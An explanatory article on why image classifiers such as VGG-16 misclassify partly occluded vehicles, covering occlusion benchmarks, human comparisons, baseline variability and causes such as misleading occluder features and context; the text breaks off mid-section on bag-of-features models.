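# Recognising partly hidden vehicles: why image classifiers fail under occlusion and what compositional models offer

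## What does it mean for an object to be partly hidden, and how is a classifier tested on it?

An object is partly occluded when something in front of it, called the occluder, hides part of it from the camera. The occluder might be a lamp post in front of a parked car or a pedestrian passing a bus. People recognise partly hidden objects with little effort, but image classifiers, the programs that name the object in a picture, make more errors on them than on fully visible objects. Much of the research on this weakness has used vehicles. *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2019) gives driving as an example of why it matters, since drivers have to detect other vehicles and pedestrians in good time even when only part of them is visible. One proposed remedy, developed largely at Johns Hopkins University, combines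 neural networks with compositional models, which represent an object as parts in an expected spatial arrangement.

Part of an object can be missing from a picture even when nothing else covers it. A car photographed from the left hides its own right-hand wheels, and a car at the edge of the frame may lose its bonnet. In *Beyond PASCAL*, Xiang, Mottaghi and Savarese (2014) labelled landmarks, such as the corners of vehicles, in thousands of photographs. They called a landmark self-occluded if the object's own shape hid it, truncated if it fell outside the picture, and occluded if another object covered it. Only the last counts as partial occlusion here, and it is common. Among the cars in their ordinary photographs, 38% had at least a third of their landmarks covered by another object or cut off by the frame.

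### How an image classifier works

Image classification means giving a picture one label from a fixed list. Finding the object is a separate task, called detection, which the vehicle tests don't require because the object already fills most of the picture.

The classifiers in most of these tests are convolutional networks (CNNs), which apply the same small learned filters across a whole image. One example is VGG-16, a CNN from 2014 used throughout the vehicle studies. It takes a square image as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, each with three colour values. The first layer slides filters of 3 by 3 pixels over the grid. At every position, it multiplies the values under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products. A high total means that the filter's pattern occurs there. Later layers repeat the operation on the output of earlier ones. Between groups of layers, pooling steps shrink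 the grid by keeping only the largest value in each 2-by-2 block.

The result is a feature map, a grid of number vectors. After VGG-16's fourth pooling step the grid measures 14 by 14, with 512 numbers at each position; after the fifth it measures 7 by 7. In the usual notation the map is *F*, with height *H*, width *W* and depth *D*, and *f*ₚ is the vector of *D* numbers at position *p*. Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020) point out in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* that the feature map preserves the spatial information of the image. For example, a wheel in the lower left of the picture affects the vectors in the lower left of the map. The correspondence is approximate, because each vector after the fourth pooling step depends on a patch about 100 pixels wide, while neighbouring vectors are only 16 pixels apart. An occluder therefore also alters vectors somewhat beyond its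 own outline.

The layers that produce the feature map form the backbone. The head is whatever comes after and turns the map into a class. It computes one score *s* for each class *y*, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P(*y*) = exp(*s*_y) / Σ_j exp(*s*_j)

The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability. *Occlusion-Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks via Inverted Cutout*, by Körschens, Bodesheim and Denzler, compares two kinds of head that treat position differently. One averages the vectors over the whole grid, which discards the position of each feature. The other gives every position its own weights, so a wheel-like feature at the bottom of the picture can count differently from the same feature at the top. VGG-16's original head, a stack of fully connected layers, is of this position-sensitive kind.

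To train a network, a program runs labelled pictures through it, compares the output with the correct labels and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Researchers usually start with a network already trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, rather than with random weights. This first stage is called pretraining. They then replace the network's head with one that has the right number of classes and continue training on their own pictures, which is called fine-tuning. In *TDAPNet*, for instance, Xiao, Kortylewski and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned the last layer of a pretrained VGG-16 for five passes through the training pictures and then the whole network for ten. Zhu and colleagues instead froze the earliest layers and adjusted the rest.

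### Why the test pictures differ from the training pictures

The simplest measure of a classifier is its accuracy, the share of test pictures it labels correctly. The test pictures must be new to the network, but they usually come from the same source as the training pictures and resemble them. High accuracy then indicates that the network will do well on more pictures of that kind. It is much weaker evidence of how the network will do on other kinds of pictures, which researchers call out-of-distribution.

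Occlusion tests use this second situation deliberately. In the standard version, researchers train a classifier only on unoccluded vehicles, then test it on vehicles with and without occluders. The reason is that the number of ways to cover an object grows exponentially, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) observe in *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting*. An object with ten parts, each either visible or hidden, has 1,024 possible patterns. If any of twenty occluders may cover each hidden part, the count rises to 21¹⁰, or about 17 trillion, even without varying the occluder's position, size or lighting. A company building a product would almost certainly add occluded pictures to its training set, but no training set covers more than a tiny fraction of these cases, so a classifier in use will keep meeting occlusions unlike any in its training. Zhu and colleagues give the same reason for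 training only on unoccluded pictures.

Strictly speaking, "unoccluded" describes only the vehicle pictures used for fine-tuning. The backbone has usually been pretrained on ImageNet, where most objects, but not all, are in full view, so the network has probably already been trained on some partly hidden objects.

### The two vehicle test sets

Most of the vehicle results come from two datasets. Occluded-Vehicles uses artificial occlusion, which the experimenters created by pasting occluders onto the pictures, while Occluded-COCO-Vehicles uses photographs with real occlusion, where the occluders were already in the scene.

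Occluded-Vehicles derives from PASCAL3D+, Xiang and colleagues' collection of twelve categories of rigid object. Six are vehicles (aeroplane, bicycle, bus, car, motorbike and train) and the rest are mostly furniture and household things. Its 22,394 ImageNet pictures usually show the object centred, unobstructed and complete, which makes them a good starting point for adding occluders. Wang and colleagues used the vehicle pictures to build a set with labelled parts; *DeepVoting* (2017) gives its size as 4,549 training and 4,507 test images. They then cut objects out of other photographs and superimposed them on the vehicles at random. They used no vehicles as occluders, to avoid confusion about the right answer.

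*Detecting Semantic Parts on Partially Occluded Objects* (2017) uses two to four pasted objects per picture. It argues that artificial occlusion is practical because the images are easy to make and the experimenter can mark exactly where the hidden parts are. In a real photograph, nobody can check the position of parts behind the occluder.

In *Combining Compositional Models and Deep Networks For Robust Object Classification under Occlusion*, Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2019) added three simpler occluders, rectangular boxes filled with plain white, random noise or a texture. The boxes are placed at random, but Körschens and colleagues note that their positions are the same for all three fillings. A difference in accuracy between white and textured boxes therefore reflects only the filling. The cut-out objects have irregular outlines, closer to those of real occluders. They also add misleading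 evidence, such as a cat's fur, ears and face, whereas a white box mainly removes information about the car.

For each picture the experimenters control how much of the vehicle disappears. A segmentation mask, which marks the pixels belonging to an object, makes this a matter of counting. If *V* is the set of pixels in the whole vehicle and *O* the set of pixels under all the occluders, then

hidden share = |*V* ∩ *O*| / |*V*|

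If a bus takes up 20,000 pixels and occluders cover 9,000 of them, the hidden share is 45%, regardless of how much background the occluders also cover. Wang and colleagues obtained each vehicle's full size from the 3D computer models that PASCAL3D+ aligns with each object. The hidden shares define four occlusion levels.

| Level | Share of the vehicle hidden | Occluders in Occluded-Vehicles | Test images in Occluded-COCO-Vehicles |
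|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0% | none | 2,036 |
| L1 | 20–40% | white, noise, texture, cut-out objects | 768 |
| L2 | 40–60% | white, noise, texture, cut-out objects | 306 |
| L3 | 60–80% | white, noise, texture, cut-out objects | 73 |

The levels are a rough guide to difficulty because every pixel counts equally. A box over a bicycle's front wheel counts the same as a box over an equal area of blank bus panel, though the first surely hides more evidence. The scale also leaves out vehicles that are less than a fifth covered, which are probably the most common on a street, and those that are more than four fifths covered.

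Kortylewski and colleagues introduced Occluded-COCO-Vehicles in 2020 because success on pasted occluders may not carry over to real ones. They cropped vehicles from MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with object outlines, and sorted them into the same four levels. The hidden share is harder to measure in these photographs because each mask covers only the visible part of the vehicle. *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a longer article with the same main title, describes relating the visible amount in each COCO picture to the PASCAL3D+ masks. The real levels therefore depend on an estimate of the whole vehicle's size and are less exact than the artificial ones.

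The occluders in the COCO pictures are poles, people and larger objects. Körschens and colleagues suggest that these tend to leave larger connected parts of the vehicle visible than pasted occluders do, which leave scattered fragments. A real occluder can also be a clue to the vehicle's class, unlike a pasted sofa. For example, a person astride a motorbike hides some of it but makes "motorbike" a better guess.

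For the COCO test, some researchers train classifiers only on unoccluded PASCAL3D+ images, so the test images differ from the training images in both source and occlusion. Others also fine-tune on a separate set of 2,036 unoccluded COCO vehicles, which removes most of the difficulty caused by the change of source. In both cases, accuracy at L0 serves as the control, because occlusion cannot explain errors at that level.

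In PASCAL3D+, the classifier trains on all twelve categories although the test pictures show only the six vehicles, so "sofa" is a possible wrong answer and blind guessing would succeed about one time in twelve. The published averages give each condition equal weight. Occluded-Vehicles has thirteen conditions, L0 plus four occluders at each of three levels. The COCO set has four, and its 73 pictures at L3 count as much as its 2,036 at L0. A single L3 picture moves the score at that level by 1.4 percentage points. A classifier whose true accuracy on such pictures was 80% could easily score anything from 71% to 89%, so differences of a few points at L3 are weak evidence on their own.

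### Robust compared with what?

A classifier is robust to occlusion if its accuracy holds up as more of the object disappears. It cannot hold up indefinitely, because covering an object destroys information. Cover the left edge of a handwritten 8 and what remains may be indistinguishable from a 3; at that point the best possible method can only guess. For visible pixels *v*, the highest accuracy that any classifier could reach is

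A* = E[ max_y P(*y* | *v*) ]

that is, the probability of the likeliest class given what is visible, averaged over all pictures. Covering more pixels can lower A* or leave it unchanged but never raise it, since a classifier with the fuller picture could always ignore the extra pixels. Nobody knows these probabilities for photographs of vehicles, so A* is out of reach as a practical yardstick, and researchers use people instead.

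In 2019 Kortylewski and colleagues asked five people to classify vehicles and handwritten digits at each occlusion level, collecting 920 answers in all. With 60–80% of the object hidden (L3), people still named 98.3% of the vehicles correctly but only 64.0% of the digits. Hiding the same share of the object thus removed much more of the information needed to recognise a digit than a vehicle. A classifier that scored 64% at L3 would match people on digits but fall far behind them on vehicles.

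Zhu and colleagues ran a larger test with 25 people and 500 pictures from the pasted-object set, more than three quarters of them at 60–80% hidden. Participants had unlimited time and typed a name for whatever was inside a red box, without knowing that the answer was always one of five vehicles. They were right 93.3% of the time. That figure leaves out 5,359 of the 25,000 answers, which fitted either none of the five categories or more than one. Counting them all as errors would lower the score to about 73%. That would be too harsh, since a classifier chooses from a list and the participants had none, but it shows that the human score depends on how these answers are counted.

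A classifier might also score higher than people, because a human score shows only that a picture contains at least enough information for that score. Human scores are most useful where people do well and a classifier does badly, because missing information then cannot explain the classifier's errors. The drop in accuracy from L0 to L3 is a poor measure of robustness by itself, because a classifier that was right half the time at every level would show no drop despite its poor accuracy. Comparisons of robustness therefore need the accuracy on unoccluded vehicles as well as the accuracy at each level of occlusion.

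## How badly do classifiers fail when parts of a vehicle are hidden?

In 2019 Kortylewski and colleagues introduced the problem with a picture of a heavily occluded bus that a convolutional network labelled as a bicycle. The network chose this label with low certainty, which is possible because the most probable of twelve classes can have a probability of just over 8%. The accuracy figures published with this one example don't show how often networks mistake buses for bicycles, because they don't break down errors by class.

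Kortylewski and colleagues trained VGG-16 on unoccluded pictures and tested it on Occluded-Vehicles, where it named 98.6% of the fully visible vehicles correctly. Accuracy fell to 87.9% when pasted objects hid 20–40% of the vehicle (L1), 66.3% at 40–60% (L2) and 42.7% at 60–80% (L3). Random guessing would score about 8%, so even at L3 the network was still getting some information from the visible parts.

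These results are out of date, because the networks discussed here all appeared between 2012 and 2017. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) found in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition* that newer networks recognise occluded objects considerably better.

People scored 98.3% at L3, 55.6 points higher than VGG-16, so missing information cannot explain most of VGG-16's errors. The human score is based on little data, though. If the 920 answers were spread evenly over vehicles and digits and over the four levels, only about 115 were for vehicles at L3, and about two of those were wrong. The true human rate could easily be a few points lower, but most of the gap would remain.

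VGG-16 also did poorly on partly hidden digits. At L3, it scored between 17.3% and 23.5%, depending on what filled the boxes covering the digits. Random guessing would score 10%, and people scored 64.0%.

### One network, three different scores

Researchers who propose a remedy usually compare it with an ordinary network, called the baseline. Several papers on occluded vehicles used VGG-16 as the baseline, but its score varied widely between them. Later in 2019, Xiao and colleagues, including Kortylewski, trained VGG-16 again to compare it with their own network, TDAPNet. VGG-16 scored 52.2% with pasted objects at L3, almost ten points more than before. In their longer 2020 article, Kortylewski and colleagues reported that VGG-16 scored 62.2% in the same condition.

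| Source of the VGG-16 score | L0 | Objects, L1 | Objects, L2 | Objects, L3 | Average of all 13 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kortylewski and colleagues, 2019 | 98.6% | 87.9% | 66.3% | 42.7% | 75.6% |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2019 | 99.4% | 92.1% | 73.0% | 52.2% | 81.8% |
| Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020 | 99.2% | 93.8% | 79.6% | 62.2% | 83.6% |

All three teams started from the same architecture. They also seem to have used the same test pictures, since the 2020 article repeats a compositional model's 2019 scores unchanged alongside its new VGG-16 scores. The most likely cause is therefore a difference in training. Settings such as the number of passes through the training pictures, or the size of each adjustment to the weights, can produce networks that give similar results on ordinary pictures but different results on unusual ones.

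Accuracy on fully visible vehicles barely predicted these failures. The three versions of VGG-16 misclassified 1.4%, 0.6% and 0.8% of those pictures, but 57.3%, 47.8% and 37.8% of the pictures with pasted objects at L3. Anyone choosing between them by the usual test on fully visible vehicles would have picked the version that Xiao and colleagues trained, although the 2020 version made fewer errors with pasted objects at every level.

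The problem looks much less serious against the 2020 baseline. At L3, the gap between people and VGG-16 falls from 55.6 points to 36.1. The apparent benefit of the proposed remedy also falls. In 2019 Kortylewski and colleagues reported that their combined system beat VGG-16 by 44.5 points with pasted objects at L3 and by 13.9 points on average. Against the 2020 baseline, the same system leads by 25.0 points and 5.9 points. This second comparison is a little unfair to the system, which contained its own VGG-16 and would presumably also have gained from better training.

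The three scores could all be correct, since each describes a single trained network. The highest is the most useful for judging a remedy, because a new design should beat the best the old one can do with the same pictures. Even at that score, VGG-16 is wrong on more than a third of the vehicles that people almost always recognise.

Two later designs, ResNet-50 and ResNeXt, did no better under this condition. ResNet-50 is a 50-layer network with shortcuts that carry information past some of its layers, and ResNeXt is a variant that splits the work of each stage among parallel branches. In the 2020 results, they scored 58.3% and 55.9% with pasted objects at L3, against 62.2% for VGG-16. Averaged over all thirteen conditions, the three networks were within a point of one another, at 84.1%, 83.4% and 83.6%. The gaps of four to six points at L3 are weak evidence that the older design is more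 robust. Retraining VGG-16 had changed its score by almost 20 points, so the gaps could easily come from training too.

### Boxes, pasted objects and real occluders

A network's error rate depends on what hides the vehicle as well as how much of it is hidden. In the 2020 results, VGG-16 misclassified 3.0–3.5% of vehicles behind boxes at L1 and 6.2% of those behind pasted objects. At L2, it misclassified 8.0–10.1% of vehicles behind boxes and 20.4% of those behind objects. The contrast at L2 was greater for ResNet-50 and ResNeXt, which made at least three times as many errors with objects as with any kind of box.

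A test that used only boxes would therefore have made these networks look quite robust with up to 60% of the vehicle hidden. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the misleading features that real objects add. But the comparison doesn't isolate those features, because cut-out objects also differ from boxes in their outlines and in which parts of the vehicle they leave visible.

At L3 the pattern was less regular. VGG-16 scored 62.2% with pasted objects, between its scores for white boxes (67.9%) and textured boxes (59.5%). ResNeXt did worst with textured boxes, at 51.2%. Only ResNet-50 still scored clearly lower with objects than with any kind of box. Perhaps a box that covers most of a vehicle leaves so little evidence that adding misleading features makes less difference.

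The boxes differ only in their filling, so they allow a cleaner comparison. ResNeXt's accuracy at L3 was 68.0% with white boxes and 51.2% with textured ones, a difference of nearly 17 points from the filling alone. ResNet-50 did better with textured boxes (71.4%) than with white ones (66.1%). The hardest filling varied between networks, so a ranking of networks could change with the kind of box used.

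In their 2020 article, Kortylewski and colleagues tested the same three designs, trained only on unoccluded PASCAL3D+ pictures, on the photographs in Occluded-COCO-Vehicles. The results allow a rough check of whether pasted objects are a good substitute for real occlusion.

| Network | L1, pasted | L1, real | L2, pasted | L2, real | L3, pasted | L3, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 93.8% | 86.8% | 79.6% | 79.1% | 62.2% | 60.3% |
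| ResNet-50 | 91.0% | 89.6% | 73.4% | 84.9% | 58.3% | 71.2% |
| ResNeXt | 94.5% | 90.7% | 76.7% | 85.9% | 55.9% | 75.3% |

At L1, all three networks made more errors with real occluders than with pasted objects. The change of photographs explains only part of this, since accuracy on unoccluded vehicles was only about a point lower in the COCO set (97.8–98.7%) than in PASCAL3D+. At L2 and L3, ResNet-50 and ResNeXt did much better with real occluders, while VGG-16 did about equally badly with both.

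The ranking of the networks also changed with the type of occluder. VGG-16 was the most accurate and ResNeXt the least with pasted objects at L3, but this order was reversed with real occluders at all three levels. The L3 result for real occluders would be weak evidence alone, since ResNeXt got 55 of the 73 pictures right and VGG-16 got 44. But L1 and L2 contain 1,074 pictures between them and show the same order, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Someone who had tested only with pasted objects would probably have chosen the wrong network for real scenes.

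Besides relying on estimated hidden shares, the comparison uses different photographs at each level of the COCO set, so the mix of vehicles, viewpoints and sizes may also vary between levels. At L3 the three networks misclassified between a quarter and two fifths of the photographs, but the published COCO results include no human score, so it is unclear how many of those errors were avoidable.

Kortylewski and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks on unoccluded COCO vehicles. They report that this improved all three standard networks at the lower levels and made them worse at L3. In their figures for L3, ResNet-50 fell from 71.2% to 67.1% and ResNeXt from 75.3% to 73.9%, but VGG-16 rose from 60.3% to 63.0%. L3 has only 73 pictures, so these changes amount to about three, one and two pictures, too few to show any effect of the fine-tuning on strongly occluded vehicles. At L1, which has 768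 pictures, all three networks improved by about two or three points and still misclassified 7–11% of the vehicles.

### People and networks on the same pictures

Zhu and colleagues also tested networks on the 500 pictures from their human test. They trained the networks on 4,049 unoccluded pictures of the same five kinds of vehicle, which do not include trains. The pasted objects hid 60–80% of the vehicle in 77% of the test pictures, 40–60% in 18.4%, and 20–40% in the remaining 4.6%. Each picture also had a copy without the pasted objects, so a network could be tested on the same vehicles with and without occlusion.

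The networks were VGG-16, AlexNet (an influential early CNN from 2012) and ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. Zhu and colleagues changed the final layers of each network to accept images of any size and classify them into the five vehicle categories.

| | Clean copies | With pasted objects |
|---|---|---|
| People | not tested | 93.3% |
| VGG-16 | 94.7% | 62.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.1% | 54.0% |
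| AlexNet | 89.8% | 50.0% |

The pasted objects lowered the networks' accuracy by 32 to 40 points. VGG-16 then appeared to be 30.7 points less accurate than people, but the size of that gap depends on how one treats the 5,359 human answers that Zhu and colleagues left out.

If people had been forced to choose among the five vehicles, as the networks were, and had guessed blindly in all those cases, they would have been right in about one case in five, and their overall score would have been about 77%, some 15 points above VGG-16. They would almost certainly have done better than blind guessing, because someone who typed a vague word such as "vehicle" had presumably seen something. The real gap in this experiment was therefore probably between 15 and 31 points, which is smaller than the published figures suggest but still large.

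The experiment also allows a rough check of the three VGG-16 baselines. Weighting their scores for pasted objects by the mix of occlusion levels that Zhu and colleagues used gives an expected accuracy of about 49% for the first 2019 baseline, 58% for that of Xiao and colleagues and 67% for the 2020 one. Zhu and colleagues measured 62.6%, which is between the last two. The first baseline therefore looks low, but the check can't establish which baseline is most typical, because Zhu and colleagues' network had a somewhat easier task, with five classes to choose from instead of twelve.

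Zhu and colleagues also tried to repair the features of an occluded picture before classifying it. They followed an earlier method that combines AlexNet with a Hopfield network, which stores patterns. Given an incomplete pattern, a Hopfield network changes it step by step until it stops changing, ideally at the stored pattern it most resembles. The researchers stored AlexNet's features for 500 unoccluded pictures in the Hopfield network, used it to adjust the features of each occluded picture, and passed the result to a simple classifier.

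The Hopfield memory raised accuracy from 40.9% to 46.8% on vehicles behind plain masks, but lowered it from 48.6% to 46.0% on vehicles behind pasted objects. Zhu and colleagues concluded that coping with plain masks does not imply coping with more realistic occluders. The result fits the difference between boxes and objects in the other tests, but does not clearly support it, because the memory also lowered accuracy on the unoccluded copies, from 85.4% to 77.7%. A Hopfield network of this size can store only about 600 patterns, which may be too few for varied photographs.

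Five years later, Kassaw and colleagues criticised the experiment for its small test set, its restriction to five classes of vehicle, its unrealistic occluders and its old networks. With 500 pictures, sampling error makes VGG-16's score uncertain by about four points either way, which is too little to explain a gap of 15 points or more. Testing only five classes of vehicle does not undermine the result for those classes, but the gap may differ for animals or household objects.

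The complaint about old networks is partly mistaken. Kassaw and colleagues give ResNet as an example of a more modern design that the experiment left out, but Zhu and colleagues did include ResNet-18, and it did worse than VGG-16. Zhu and colleagues did not test a larger ResNet, though, and the 2020 results suggest that size could matter. In those results, ResNet-50 was no better than VGG-16 with pasted objects at L3 but scored about 11 points higher with real occluders.

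The objection to the occluders is therefore more serious. Zhu and colleagues described their task as a test of robustness to real-world occlusion, but it used combinations that hardly ever occur, such as a sofa pasted over an aeroplane. Their experiment shows that people coped far better than these networks with strange and heavily covered pictures, but not how large the difference would be with the poles, pedestrians and other vehicles that hide parts of a car on an ordinary street.

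## Why do they fail, and does training on occluded pictures cure it?

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for these errors. First, there are far more ways to hide an object than a training set can include. Second, an occluder adds misleading features, and an ordinary classification head has no built-in way to discount them. Third, networks also rely on an object's usual surroundings. Fourth, some networks make little use of how an object's parts are arranged. Several of these causes may contribute to the same error, but the experimental evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

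### The number of ways to hide an object

VGG-16's final feature map is a grid of 7 by 7, or 49, positions. If occluders hide 24 of them, just under half, the number of possible patterns is

49! / (24! × 25!) ≈ 6.3 × 10¹³

A computer generating a million of these patterns a second would need two years to produce them all, and they would cover only one vehicle from one viewpoint. *Deep Nets* (2018), a critical review of deep learning in computer vision, makes a similar calculation. Someone drawing a single object by computer might choose 13 settings, such as camera position, lighting and texture. With 1,000 possible values for each setting, there are 10³⁹ different pictures. The review concludes that a training set covering the full complexity of real scenes would have to be impossibly large.

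The figure for the 7-by-7 grid overestimates how many patterns occur in practice, because it treats every position as independent. Most of the patterns it counts are scattered specks that no ordinary object would produce. *Towards Scene Understanding with Detailed 3D Object Representations* (2014) points out that hidden parts follow recurring patterns, since the shape of the occluder determines which parts disappear together. *End2End Occluded Face Recognition by Masking Corrupted Features* (2021) uses only 101 of the 65,536 possible patterns on a 4-by-4 grid, one for each rectangle that fits in the grid and one for no occlusion.

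On a 7-by-7 grid, the same restriction leaves 785 patterns, only 16 of which cover exactly 24 positions. Rectangles are too simple a model for some real occluders, such as the fences and leaves that Kassaw and colleagues imitated in a separate set of test pictures. The realistic number of 24-position patterns is therefore between just 16 and as many as 63 trillion, and probably much nearer 16 for compact occluders such as pedestrians and parked cars.

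A large number of possible pictures doesn't by itself cause errors. Unoccluded vehicles also vary in more ways than any training set can include, yet networks recognise about 99% of new ones. A network can't be trained on every possible occlusion, but it might still learn enough from a small sample to cope with the rest. In 2019, Kortylewski and colleagues cautiously called the number and variety of occlusions "one possible explanation" for the gap between people and networks.

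### Training with occluders on one side only

In the same work, Kortylewski and colleagues tested how well training on some occlusions prepares a network for others. They trained VGG-16 on unoccluded handwritten digits and digits with boxes in the right half of the picture. They tested it with boxes in either half, hiding 20–40% of the digit. For a second version of the network, they used only white boxes in training, again on the right.

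| Boxes in training | Half covered in the test | White boxes | Noise boxes | Textured boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right half, all fillings | Right | 97.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Right half, all fillings | Left | 76.2% | 71.7% | 73.6% |
| Right half, white only | Right | 97.1% | 93.4% | 93.8% |
| Right half, white only | Left | 80.8% | 63.9% | 67.4% |

Training on digits with boxes in the right half worked very well when the test boxes were in the same half, but accuracy was 21 to 26 points lower when the boxes moved to the left. Changing what filled the boxes lowered accuracy much less than moving them. The network trained only with white boxes still recognised more than 93% of digits when noise or texture covered the right half.

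VGG-16's position-sensitive head may explain the difference. The left half of the digit was always available during training, so the network never had to classify digits without it. Kortylewski and colleagues did not make this argument, and they concluded that the relation between biased training and accuracy needed further study.

The left half of the digits may also contain more of the information that distinguishes them, which could explain some of the drop. The experiment did not include a network trained with boxes only on the left, which would have tested this. But missing information can't explain the whole drop, because the researchers' combined system scored 82–83% on the same left-covered digits. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a mismatch between training and test occlusions causes errors, at least on digits. It also shows that a network trained on many occluded pictures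 can still do poorly on occlusions unlike those in its training set.

### False evidence from the occluder

Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2025), in *OASIC*, distinguish two effects of an occluder: the loss of visible information and the distracting patterns that can mislead a classifier. A simplified head with a single layer shows how the two combine. It multiplies the feature vector *f*ₚ at each position by a set of weights *w* for class *y*, and adds up the results:

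*s*_y = Σₚ *w*_{y,p} · *f*ₚ

Suppose an occluder covers the positions in a set *O* and replaces each *f*ₚ there with a new vector *g*ₚ. The score then changes by

Δ*s*_y = Σ_{p∈O} *w*_{y,p} · *g*ₚ − Σ_{p∈O} *w*_{y,p} · *f*ₚ

The first sum is the evidence the occluder adds, and the second is the evidence lost. For example, a fully visible bus might score 8 for "bus" and 3 for "bicycle". An occluder that takes 5 points from "bus" and 1 from "bicycle" leaves scores of 3 and 2, so the answer is still right. If the occluder is a chair whose thin metal legs also add 2 points to "bicycle", the scores become 3 and 4, and the answer is wrong.

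This formula does not give a position less weight when its features look out of place. VGG-16's actual head has several layers and could in principle learn to do so, but training on unoccluded pictures gives it little opportunity.

Xiao and colleagues provided the most direct test of this explanation while developing TDAPNet. Their network stores several typical feature maps, called prototypes, for each class and chooses the class of the prototype nearest to the picture. The basic version compares every position equally. A second version uses partial matching, which gives each position a weight *A*ₚ and calculates the distance to a prototype *c* as

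*d* = ½ Σₚ *A*ₚ² ‖*f*ₚ − *c*ₚ‖²

The weight is high where the features are strong and resemble patterns the network learned from the training pictures. An occluder's features usually don't resemble these patterns, so they affect the distance less.

Both versions were trained only on unoccluded vehicles. Partial matching raised average accuracy on Occluded-Vehicles from 83.5% to 92.1%, while accuracy on fully visible vehicles hardly changed. At L3, accuracy on occluded vehicles rose from 61.5% to 74.5% with pasted objects and from 61.9% to 84.0% with white boxes. The improvement with white boxes suggests that even a blank patch disturbs an ordinary comparison, because its features differ from the expected ones. Retraining can shift such scores, but the same team trained both versions, and the gain at L3 with white boxes is large enough that it is hard to attribute to retraining alone.

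An occluder also changes the features around it, and discounting the hidden positions does not undo this. Oberweger et al. (2018), in *Making Deep Heatmaps Robust to Partial Occlusions for 3D Object Pose Estimation*, compared a network's feature maps for the same picture with and without an occluder. The differences grew in deeper layers, where each vector draws on a larger patch of the picture, even when the training pictures had included occlusion. The comparison used only two examples, but the effect follows from how convolutional networks work.

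Xiao and colleagues tried to reduce this contamination by feeding their position weights back to an early layer and processing the picture again. One extra pass raised average accuracy only from 92.1% to 92.3%. Accuracy with pasted objects at L3 rose from 74.5% to 76.8%, but accuracy with white boxes fell from 84.0% to 81.1%. Most of the benefit therefore came from discounting the occluder's features in the final comparison, though a better method of removing contamination might have achieved more.

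### Monkeys, guitars and elephants

Networks can also go wrong by relying on context, the objects and scenery that usually accompany something. Wang and colleagues pasted a guitar, a bicycle or a motorbike over a photograph of a monkey in a jungle. Each time, a deep network mistook the monkey for a human. It also mistook the guitar and the bicycle's handlebar for birds.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the network had presumably seen people with musical instruments and birds in jungles, but never a monkey with a guitar. The explanation is plausible, but three chosen pictures can't confirm it. The guitar also covered part of the monkey and may have hidden the features that distinguish monkeys from people. Placing the guitar beside the monkey, or covering the same area with a plain shape, would have been a useful control.

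Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, studied the effect more systematically, using detectors instead of classifiers. They pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room and moved it around. At some positions the detector missed the elephant or labelled it a chair. Its results for other objects changed too. It relabelled a chair as a couch and no longer detected a cup and a book.

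To measure how common such changes were, the researchers moved pasted objects across 29 pictures in steps of five pixels. At each position, they matched the detector's boxes to those for the original picture and calculated the average overlap. They counted the scene as disturbed if this average fell below 0.5, a fairly loose standard, and found disturbance at 20.6% of positions. The figure fell to 6.7% when they excluded positions where the pasted object covered more than a fifth of any original object's box, and to 4.5% when they excluded all positions where it covered any part of one. A pasted object can therefore change the detection of things it doesn't touch, but most of the disturbance in this test involved some overlap.

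Unfamiliar combinations of objects explain only some of these results. Rosenfeld and colleagues also copied objects to new places within the same photograph, so that every kind of object belonged there, and still found errors. The detector labelled a cow's foot as a remote control when it was near a television, and a partly covered plant as a handbag or cup when it was near a person's hand. In both cases the detector seems to have used context, because it gave an ambiguous shape the label that suited its surroundings.

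Rosenfeld and colleagues list several other possible causes, including the sharp edges of pasted objects and non-maximum suppression, the step in which a detector proposes many overlapping boxes and discards those that overlap with a better-scoring one. If an occluder removes the best box, a box it would have suppressed may survive, and the change can spread across the picture. Image classifiers have no such step, so the elephant experiment is only indirect evidence about them.

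One of their tests is more relevant to classifiers. A detector had labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra, and blacking out everything outside the cat's box did not change the label. When the researchers also blacked out the pixels inside the box that didn't belong to the cat, the label became "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog". Features from surrounding pixels can evidently interfere with recognition even when those pixels contain no meaningful context. This is only one picture, but it shows why an error near a strange object isn't necessarily a mistake about context.

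Context probably explains few of the errors on the vehicle tests. In their longer 2020 article, Kortylewski and colleagues report that modelling context separately had no significant effect on their classification results, because the crops remove most of the background. Context can also help when little of the object is visible, and *Improving Classification of Occluded Objects through Scene Context* (2025) treats it as part of the remedy.

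### Features without an arrangement

A network might recognise a bicycle from wheel-like patches without using the arrangement of the wheels and frame. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network called BagNet that can work only this way. It calculates the evidence for each class separately in every small patch, then averages the results over the picture, so rearranging the patches would not change its answer. A picture of five separate wheels could give BagNet more evidence for "bicycle" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

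With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, BagNet placed the correct class among its top five guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures, which belong to 1,000 classes. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, it scored 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. A network can therefore classify ordinary photographs well without using how the patches are arranged, so training on such photographs may do little to teach it their arrangement.

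Brendel and Bethge then tested whether standard networks behave similarly. They scrambled photographs in a way that roughly preserves local textures but destroys overall shape. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled pictures very hard to recognise.

In another test, they masked separate patches of a picture one at a time and then all together. If a network simply adds up local evidence, the separate effects should sum to the combined effect:

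*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with all patches masked) = Σᵢ [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with patch *i* masked)]

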